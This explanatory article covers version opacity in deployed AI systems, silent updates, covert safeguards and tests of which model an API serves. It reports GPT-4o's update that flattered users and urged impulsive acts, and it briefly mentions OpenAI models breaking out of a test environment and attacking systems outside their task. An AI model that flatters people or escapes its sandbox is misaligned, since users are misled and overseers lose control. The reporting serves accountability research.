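# Knowing what a deployed AI system is running: versions, training data, code and self-modification

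## What is a deployed AI system made of, and who can see each part?

A deployed AI system is a trained model together with the software and hardware through which people use it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and determine how the model turns input into output. In a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, the input and output are mostly text. The weights alone keep no record of earlier conversations and cannot search the web or open a file. Other software, between the user and the model, does these things.

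Up to three companies may help produce one answer. The developer trains the model, the host runs it on servers, and the deployer builds it into a product, such as a bank's customer-service assistant. OpenAI does all three for ChatGPT. When a bank rents Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic is the developer, Amazon is the host, and the bank is the deployer. The deployer's software sends requests to a hosted model and receives answers through an interface called an API. The company that sells this access, whether developer or host, is the provider.

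Anyone who wants to check a deployed AI system needs to know which version of the model is answering, what data it was trained on, and what code surrounds it. A safety report is less useful when readers don't know which version was tested. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives test results for systems named gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but its API offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates*, their survey of what nine model providers disclose, that an auditor cannot tell which dated version produced the published results.

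Buyers have less reason to trust a model's test scores if they don't know what it was trained on. If a buyer compares models on a set of exam questions, and one model's training data happened to include those questions, its high score may reflect little more than memorization.

The same model can perform much better or worse depending on the software around it, which engineers call the harness. The harness supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and permissions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a test on 50 mobile-app programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% with one harness and 12% with another. The test was small and did not hold computing effort equal, so the sixfold gap is a rough figure. Still, a buyer who sees only "Claude Opus 4.5" beside a score does not know how well the product will perform.

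### From the question to the answer

Suppose a tenant uploads her lease to a chatbot and asks whether she can move out early. Her question will pass through most of the following parts, in an order that depends on the product.

Two tenants who ask ChatGPT the same question about the same lease can get different answers because their plans and account settings differ. The menu entry "GPT-6" covers two models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6 Sol answers at the four thinking levels from Instant to Extra High, and GPT-6 Astra answers at the Pro level. Free users get GPT-5.6 Luna. A subscriber on the $200 plan who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to an older model, GPT-5.6 Thinking. OpenAI also lets users write standing instructions and adjust the warmth and formatting of replies.

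The next part is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider or deployer places before the user's message. Adding a sentence that tells the model to refer legal questions to a lawyer would change the answer the tenant gets without changing the weights. Anthropic puts a system prompt at the start of every conversation in its own apps and revises it from time to time. It publishes one version for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, other chats use other versions, which the company does not publish there. The API is separate, and deployers write their own prompts for it.

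The harness then gathers the other text the model will need: the lease, any web pages it has looked up, and notes saved from earlier chats. Anthropic's *Release notes* list memory as on by default for individual plans and off by default for Team and Enterprise customers. Changes to retrieval can also affect the model's answers, and they are easy to overlook. If the lease is long, the software may pass along only the passages that its search method ranks highest. A revision to that method could drop the clause on early termination, and the model would then answer confidently from the wrong passages.

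Safeguard classifiers are smaller AI systems that detect requests in restricted areas, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. On Anthropic's Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, they check everything that goes into the model, including memory, files and search results, so a passage in an attachment can set one off even when the typed question is harmless. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company's work on these checks includes considering "account trust signals", but doesn't list them. A stricter threshold can turn an answer into a refusal or an answer from a different model.

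A router chooses which model answers a request. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a cybersecurity request to Opus 5.5, its apps rerun the request on the less capable Opus 4.8, show a notice and label the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. API customers have to turn this fallback on. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, each response then names the model that served it, and later turns of the conversation may go straight to the substitute for about an hour. Anthropic does not publish the default routing for each model in its API's model listing. The fallback also depends on the host, so the same request can be answered on one platform and refused on another. *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, warns that the setting has no effect on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's platforms, although Anthropic has since extended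 it to one of its Google Cloud offerings.

OpenAI tested a similar arrangement in 2025. Nick Turley, its head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT might switch models for a single message on a sensitive topic and would name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). OpenAI still allows automatic switching for safety.

The text then reaches the weights. The host chooses the precision of the stored weights, meaning how many bits each one gets. Fewer bits take less memory and usually give faster answers. Reducing the number of bits, called quantization, rounds the weights, because a 16-bit number can take up to 65,536 values and a 4-bit number at most 16. This rounding can change what the model writes. Of seven hosts in Abraham and Bucknall's survey, only Together AI discloses the precision it uses for each model. It serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4.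 Groq, another host, serves the same model without disclosing the precision.

Inference software runs the model's calculations on specialised chips. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers can ask for repeatable picks by fixing a "seed" for the random numbers, but Microsoft promises only a best effort and says in the reference pages for its OpenAI service that "Determinism is not guaranteed". Chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, and one changed token early in an answer can change the rest. Microsoft's API returns a code called the system fingerprint, which customers can watch for changes in the system behind the API.

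If the tenant's product can use tools, the model may output a request to run one, such as a search of local tenancy law or a calculation of a notice period. The harness checks whether its permissions allow this, runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model. Small changes to the harness can add up to a large difference in performance. Gertler and colleagues report a comparison in which engineers kept the same model and 169 programming tasks but changed the harness, and the number of complete solutions rose from 43 to 72. Safety also depends on the harness. After its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI reported that using its production harness and system prompt instead of its research set-up could cut the models' measured tendency to attack systems outside the task more than 100-fold. That figure comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments on one evaluation.

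An output filter may check the answer as it appears. Classifiers on Anthropic's API can stop a reply partway, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes. If the customer has set up a fallback and is receiving the text as the model generates it, a second model continues where the first stopped. The tenant could then read a single paragraph written by two models. The API marks where the second model takes over, but whether she sees the mark depends on the deployer.

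### What a model's name pins down

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier. An alias is a name that the provider can later point to a different snapshot. OpenAI's *Shared*, a list of the names its API accepts, includes both "gpt-5.2" and "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". The form of a name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. At Anthropic, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot, but "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot. In Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, the short name "fable" means Fable 5.1 in most sessions and Fable 5 in sessions through one type of company gateway. Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of the nine providers publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. None of the seven providers with a consumer chatbot discloses which dated snapshot runs it.

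Providers also revise models without renaming them. In February 2026, OpenAI changed the style and quality of GPT-5.2 Instant's responses in both ChatGPT and the API. In August it made a similar change to GPT-5.6 Sol. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) says the aim was more reliable facts and more focused answers. OpenAI announced both changes. A silent update is a change that materially affects behaviour and that the provider does not publicly disclose, and several cases are on record.

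Even when a snapshot identifier is accurate, much of the system can still vary. Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's GPT-5 models with a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not apply, so the same model behaves differently on the two services. Abraham and Bucknall sort such changes into a model layer (the weights and their precision), a system layer (prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tools, routing) and a surface layer (differences between the chatbot and the API). They argue that current governance rules apply mainly to the model layer, while many of the changes happen in the other two.

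### Who sees which part

The table shows who can usually see each part when the developer, host and deployer are separate companies and the developer keeps the weights private. A company that fills two roles can see everything that either role can see.

| Part | User | Deployer | Host | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account settings | Own choices | Yes | Only what the request carries | No | On request |
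| System prompt | Rarely in full | Yes, for its own | Text sent to it | Not normally | On request |
| Memory and retrieved documents | Partly | Yes | Text sent to it | Not normally | On request |
| Safeguard classifiers and output filter | A refusal or notice | Its own; otherwise refusal codes | Its own | Its own | Public descriptions; more on request |
| Router | Sometimes a label | Its own; otherwise the model name returned | Its own | Its own | Public descriptions; more on request |
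| Weights | No | No | Holds a copy | Yes | Rarely |
| Numerical precision | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Only by agreement with the host | On request |
| Inference software and hardware | No | Settings and some change codes | Yes | Only by agreement with the host | On request |
| Tools and permissions | Some activity | Yes | Tool requests in the text | Not normally | On request |
| Training data | Public summary | Public summary | Public summary | Yes | Public summary; more on request |

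A regulator starts from the same public pages as everyone else, and what more it can get "on request" depends on whether a law covers the system. The EU AI Act, for instance, has articles on technical documentation and automatic event logs, but they concern systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Gertler and colleagues found no law that prescribes a common record of the harness.

Although the deployer is responsible to its customers for the product, it knows only its own prompts and tools well. For information about the model, it relies on the model name in a response and the provider's documentation.

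### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their weights as a file. Anyone who runs that file on their own machines can check the version by computing the file's hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and comparing it with the one the developer published. They also choose the precision, the inference software and the harness, and nobody outside can alter these without breaking in. Customers of a hosted model send text and receive text, but cannot inspect or control anything in between. Many people use downloadable models through a host, which brings back most of the uncertainty, as the case of gpt-oss-120b at Groq shows.

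A downloaded file still does not reveal the training data, and the reason lies in how training works. The software shows the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. In its simplest form, the final value of a weight is

w_final = w_start − (s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + s_T g_T)

where g_t is the direction and size of the correction that batch t calls for, s_t is a small step size, and T is the number of batches. The file holds only the total. Many different collections of text could lead to much the same total, just as 4 + 6 and 7 + 3 both make 10. There is also far less room in the weights than in the data. A model of 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, whereas 15 trillion tokens of training text, at about four bytes a token, come to 60 terabytes, over 400 times as much. Fragments do survive, and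 researchers can sometimes recover them, but the file contains no list of sources.

The Open Source AI Definition, which Gertler and colleagues discuss, covers a system's weights, the code used to train and run it, and information about its data. Users of hosted models usually get much less. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's *Choosing a model* described the training data as publicly available information through July 2025 and referred readers to the company's transparency pages for more.

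### Three problems under one word

Writers on AI often call this opacity. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"*, the classic analysis, distinguishes three sources of it: deliberate secrecy by companies and states, the public's lack of the technical skill to read code, and a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and the way people reason. Burrell worked mainly from examples such as spam filters. Her distinctions also apply to deployed language models, but these models raise another difficulty that her list does not single out.

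Companies withhold some information they could disclose. Anthropic could publish its remaining system prompts, and Groq could state its numerical precision. Abraham and Bucknall take Together AI's disclosure as evidence that the other hosts could disclose too but choose not to. Commercial secrecy and fear of misuse may be good reasons to withhold some details. For example, a precise account of what triggers a classifier would help people evade it.

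Other information is available but unreadable. Anyone can open a file of downloaded weights and find billions of numbers, with no indication of what each one does. More disclosure does not help here, and progress depends on research into what people can learn from weights.

Outsiders cannot check some of the claims that providers publish. Anthropic states that it does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, and has said that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform. These commitments are useful and may be true, but the model name in an API response is not independent evidence for them, because the provider supplies it. Abraham and Bucknall looked for any public means of matching an API response to the exact system that a safety report describes, and found none at any of the nine providers. One rater did the scoring from public documents and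 ordinary API access, and a co-author then audited the evidence. This finding covers only what outsiders can verify, not the records that providers keep internally. Anthropic came closest, stating in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that the evaluations ran on the final released snapshot, although some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores across several internal versions.

The hosting service Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a customer who notes the hash during testing can request the same version months later. Abraham and Bucknall regard this as proof that a working commercial service can tie a test to a fixed version. The customer still has to trust that Replicate's servers are running the version with that hash.

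## How do deployed systems change without their users knowing?

Few hosting services give each deployment a hash as Replicate does, so most customers learn that a model has changed only if the provider tells them. A silent update is a material change that the provider does not announce. It can be unintentional, and software bugs caused some of the best-documented cases. Abraham and Bucknall apply a stricter test when they score providers, counting a change as silent unless the provider ties it to a named version and a date. They would still count a change as silent if the provider announced only that its chatbot had become friendlier.

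### Weights, surrounding system and product

Abraham and Bucknall's layers differ in how fast a change can reach users and how easily anyone can trace it. A developer can change the weights by training the model further or by replacing it with a smaller model trained to imitate it (distillation).

Changes to the system around the model can be much quicker. Engineers can often edit a prompt or reduce the computation allowed for each answer within hours, and the model's name stays the same. A chatbot may also switch models mid-conversation while the same company's API does not, so a developer who tests only the API will miss the switch.

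### New weights under an old name: GPT-4o

In the year after GPT-4o launched in May 2024, OpenAI made five major updates to it in ChatGPT. Each involved new training, but the name stayed the same. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update that went wrong. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, ChatGPT users had used three different systems called GPT-4o: the previous version, the update, and the update with an edited system prompt.

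OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers on several signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for likely approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If only quality counts, training favours the frank answer. If quality counts for 60% and approval for 40%, the totals are

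frank: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

flattering: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.78

and training now favours flattery, although nobody chose it as a goal. OpenAI believes that something like this happened, and that other changes in the same update contributed.

OpenAI's tests before launch had looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process and went ahead. It did not announce the update because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. Afterwards it promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models. The notices about GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 fit that promise, though outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has announced every change.

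### An edited prompt: Grok

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that got such a reply after asking about a player's statistics.

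Users noticed the problem at once because Grok's replies were so far off the subject. Two days later, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated company policy. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change when Grok briefly censored certain sources in February.

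xAI promised stricter reviews, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its system prompts on GitHub, a site where anyone can follow changes to a file. Publication makes an official edit easy to see. It would not necessarily reveal an unofficial one, since outsiders cannot confirm that the published prompt is the one in use.

### Faults in Claude's servers, 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the model.

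From August 5, Anthropic misrouted some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, at first about 0.8%, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests made through Amazon and stayed below 0.0004% of those made through Google. The risk of a bad answer therefore differed by platform for several weeks, although Anthropic aims for equal quality on all of them.

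On August 25 a faulty setting on one type of chip began to give high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare. A few users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer.

The remaining bug was in the software that picks each token. Claude is too large for one chip, so this software gathers probabilities from many chips and sorts them. Some of the calculations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first, and the most probable token sometimes vanished from the list. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of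 requests processed together, and the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the bugs had appeared. Persistent user complaints led Anthropic to investigate in late August. On September 12, it told customers in a status-page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes. It published the full account on September 17, six weeks after the first bug. In that account, Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The technical detail makes its explanation of the bugs credible, but customers cannot check the general claim about never reducing quality.

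### Changes to Claude Code, 2026

Another wave of complaints in spring 2026 concerned Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users described very different symptoms depending on when they worked and which features they used. Anthropic's own account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, identifies three changes.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. This shortened waits but made the answers slightly worse. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent, and the company reversed the change on April 7 after more complaints.

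On March 26, Anthropic changed how Claude resumed sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. To make resuming cheaper, the change was meant to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn. Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Human reviewers, automated reviews and several kinds of test all missed the bug, which Anthropic fixed on April 10.

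On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction on April 20.

None of this affected the API, so someone who checked Opus 4.6 through the API that April would have found nothing wrong, even though people using the same model in Claude Code had good reason to complain.

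### Hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, alongside Claude Mythos 5. The two have the same weights, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards and is available only to vetted partners. In its launch post, Anthropic told users that Fable's classifiers would send requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the less capable Opus 4.8. They would do the same with requests that looked like attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. Users would get a notice each time.

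Anthropic described one more safeguard in its *System Card* (2026), the 319-page safety document that accompanied the launch. It applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Willison (2026) quotes the original paragraph in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. In it, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable would keep answering, but less effectively, instead of handing the request to another model.

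Anthropic said it could modify the prompt, use steering vectors, or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Steering vectors are sets of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of weights, often extra ones attached to the originals. The company expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

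Anthropic had disclosed this policy on launch day, though only people who read far enough would have seen it. Users could not find out whether the policy had affected a particular answer.

Critics noticed the paragraph within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly released models, called the loss of access "in an under the table fashion" appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the charge that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, disagrees with Howard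 and accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from using the model for such work. It still calls the original approach a serious mistake.

Anthropic apologised and changed course within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's reasons for making the safeguard invisible. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can target requests more narrowly. Anthropic had therefore expected to launch sooner and with very few false positives (harmless requests that set off the safeguard). It now called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said that users should be able to see which safeguards are in place and why. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason for refusing them.

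The card's changelog records the reversal under June 11. Anthropic rewrote the description of the safeguards and removed a footnote about the alignment of models running the earlier version. It kept a passage on model welfare but labelled it as referring to that version. The passage describes the method as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". According to the passage, early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures. The revised card replaces the original paragraph, so readers need an old copy or a quotation such as Willison's to see what Anthropic first announced.

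A visible fallback still affects what customers get. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks, Anthropic found that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. An evaluator who knows about the fallback can use it to explain most or all of the gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights. If the fallback were hidden, the evaluator would probably attribute the gap to the model itself.

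Anthropic has kept visible fallbacks for later models. On Opus 5.5, flagged requests about biology or frontier model development go to Opus 5, a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. Opus 5 then stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If users turn automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and they can reword the message or choose Opus 5 themselves. This gives them more information and control than OpenAI's 2025 test, in which ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

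### How much providers disclose

These cases became public because users complained or someone read the fine print. They cannot show how common silent updates are, since a change too subtle to attract complaints usually leaves no public trace. It is easier to observe whether providers publish the information that outsiders would need to notice and date a change, and Abraham and Bucknall measured this.

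The Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, covers nine providers and seven hosts. It has 29 main questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement of old models and safety reports, and a provider can earn up to 37 points. One rater did the scoring and logged more than 270 pieces of evidence for a co-author to audit. When every provider scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting the result. The average score was 16.4 points, or 44%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8, although Meta's API was partly closed during the study. A low score is evidence of poor disclosure, but it does not show that a provider has changed anything in secret.

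| What the provider offers | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documentation of how to request a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Changelog entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to link an API response to its safety evaluation | 0 |

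The alias "deepseek-chat", which the Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered since May 2024, shows why the list of snapshots matters. The model behind it changed across ten documented releases in 19 months, or about one every two months. A company that wrote "deepseek-chat" into its software in 2024 would have moved from model to model without editing its code. An attentive customer could have followed the changes in DeepSeek's release notes. But the company's initial tests would have described a model that its software no longer used. Groq goes further and automatically sends requests for some older models in Meta's downloadable Llama family to newer ones.

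The scorecard leaves out routing because Abraham and Bucknall found no provider whose API responses showed how it had routed a request. Anthropic's opt-in fallback, introduced in June 2026, is a partial exception because the response records the switch.

Another audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, reached a similar result with a somewhat different test. The paper, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reviews public documentation from seven developers and six hosts. None of the 13 fully meets its standard, which requires a provider to identify the version it evaluated, show in the API which version is answering, and explain when a change in behaviour leads to new tests or narrows earlier safety claims.

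The paper also reports four limited experiments on live systems. One examined answers that steer a user away from a risky request without openly refusing it. Another compared DeepSeek V3 across different endpoints, the addresses to which software sends requests. A third looked for differences between languages within a single deployment, and the fourth looked for changes over 30 days under settings meant to remove randomness. The experiments found that behaviour could vary in each of these ways, but did not estimate how often it does. They also could not establish the cause of any difference, because the providers do not publicly tie the running system to a specific evaluated version. Better tests on outputs can give stronger evidence that something has changed, but they have the same difficulty explaining why.

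### Update opacity

Update opacity is the inability to explain why a new version of a system answers differently from the old one. Announcing the update does not remove this opacity, since a customer may know the version number and release date but not know why the model now refuses a request it used to answer.

Even when outsiders know that a system has been changed, they often cannot tell whether the change caused a strange answer. Around the time of the "white genocide" episode, Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. When The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported this, xAI had not clarified whether the May 14 prompt change was responsible.

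Developers have the same trouble, even with full access to their systems. OpenAI had GPT-4o's weights, training signals and test results, yet it offered only an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have caused the flattery. To be certain, it would probably have had to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time. Anthropic could not reproduce its token-selection bug on Sonnet 4 and rolled back the code there as a precaution. The bug behaved differently depending on whether debugging tools were on.

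The effects of prompt edits are easier to explain, because an engineer can delete one line and run the tests again. Anthropic found the harmful word limits in Claude Code this way. The method identified the line that lowered the score, but not why shorter messages led to worse code.

### Can silence be justified?

The strongest reason to change a system without announcing it is an urgent security fix. Suppose a provider learns that a certain phrase makes its model reveal other customers' data. If the provider describes the fix before every server has it, attackers will know what to try. But this justifies a delay of only days or perhaps weeks, and the provider can publish the details once every server has the fix.

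Anthropic's argument for Fable 5 would justify hiding a safeguard from users for as long as it is running. The argument has some force, because people can reword a refused request until it goes through, but they may not realise that a mediocre answer is the result of a safeguard. Anthropic also warned that, with the visible replacement, users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

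Safeguards can be strong even when they are visible. In a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5's classifiers and found no universal jailbreak, a method that works across many requests. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Hiding the safeguards would not have stopped a determined competitor, who could have noticed the difference by comparing Fable's answers with those of other models.

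Secrecy can seriously harm people whose requests the classifier flags by mistake. They could reword the request, complain or use another product if they could see the safeguard, but when it is hidden they may spend days trying to fix code that the provider has deliberately made worse. They also can't report an error they don't know about, which makes it harder for the provider to discover that its estimate of false positives is too low.

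Evaluators could draw the wrong conclusion about a risk that Anthropic takes seriously. Anthropic restricted Fable 5 partly because AI systems may speed up the development of more powerful AI. Outside researchers measuring the model's ability to do this would have sent the kind of requests whose answers the hidden safeguard was built to weaken. They could have published a reassuringly low score that was a poor measure of the model's real ability.

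Providers also make many small changes, and a notice for each one could make the important ones easy to miss. But providers cannot reliably tell in advance which changes will have small effects. OpenAI thought the April 2025 update was subtle, and Anthropic tested its word limits for weeks without seeing any harm. This is a reason not to base the disclosure threshold on the provider's expectations. Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers based on measured behaviour and on which component has changed.

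For most safeguards, a short, dated notice that something has changed, without explaining how it works, would be a reasonable compromise. Evaluators would know to repeat their tests, customers would find it easier to work out why a product had begun to behave oddly, and attackers would learn little. Such a notice would not have been enough for Fable 5's original safeguards, because a researcher who receives a weakened answer needs to know that that particular answer was weakened.

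## Can a customer test which model is answering?

Meta developed Llama 3.1 and published its weights, so a company that pays a host for the model could also run its own copy, send the same question to both and compare the answers. The answers may not match, even if both are told to pick the most probable token every time. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this with two small open models and 100 questions. None of the answers from the hosting services exactly matched the ones from their own machines.

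Honest hosts produce mismatches too, because computers round numbers. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. It rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Hosts process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that a customer's result therefore depends partly on other customers' use of the service. Successive requests may also go to different chips. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model writes.

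### Comparing two sets of answers

One mismatch proves little, but a large number of answers can reveal a difference. The customer collects answers from the API and from a trusted reference, such as its own copy of the weights, using the same prompts and settings. It then compares the two samples with a two-sample test. The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt, the API and the reference give each possible answer with the same probability. The customer rejects this hypothesis if the samples differ more than chance would explain. The significance level is the rate of false alarms the customer will accept, often 5%, and the power is the probability of detecting a real difference.

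Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the difference with a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It needs a kernel, which is a rule for scoring how similar two answers are. Their kernel lines up two answers and counts the positions where they agree. The formula is

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

where p and p′ are separate answers from the reference P, q and q′ are separate answers from the API Q, k is the similarity score, and E means the average. In words, it is the average similarity among the reference's answers, plus the average similarity among the API's answers, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. If both groups come from the same model, answers are as similar across the groups as within them, and the result is zero.

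For example, the reference might answer a yes-or-no prompt with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, while the API answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two API answers with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and one answer from each with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08.

Even samples from identical models rarely give an MMD of exactly zero. To see how large an MMD chance alone can produce, the customer splits all the answers at random into two groups and recalculates it, perhaps 1,000 times. If the original MMD is larger than 95% of the recalculated ones, it is significant at the 5% level. The test can still miss a difference, because the kernel compares each position separately. Two models that use the same words equally often in each position, but combine them differently,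 would have an MMD of zero.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, Gao and colleagues' test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognise its model's text.) The test was much weaker at detecting when a host had stored 32-bit weights in 16 bits.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests, run in summer 2024, of 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies. Eleven endpoints produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and on one task the outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Together AI passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded that company, although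 the researchers say they shared nothing with any of the hosts before publication.

Quantization, a watermark or a mistake in the sampling software can make a host fail the test even if it has not swapped the model. Only two of the nine companies disclosed such changes at the time, so customers of the others could not tell which explanation was right. The results are also two years old, which makes them weak evidence about these hosts today.

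### Smaller budgets and smaller changes

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the API only once and generate 100 answers to it on their own copy of the model. They measure how predictable each answer's wording is by taking each token's rank in the model's list of likely next tokens and averaging the logarithms of those ranks. They then sort the 100 answers from most to least predictable and give the API's answer a position between 0 and 1, according to where it falls in that order.

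If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere. Over n prompts, the positions should spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

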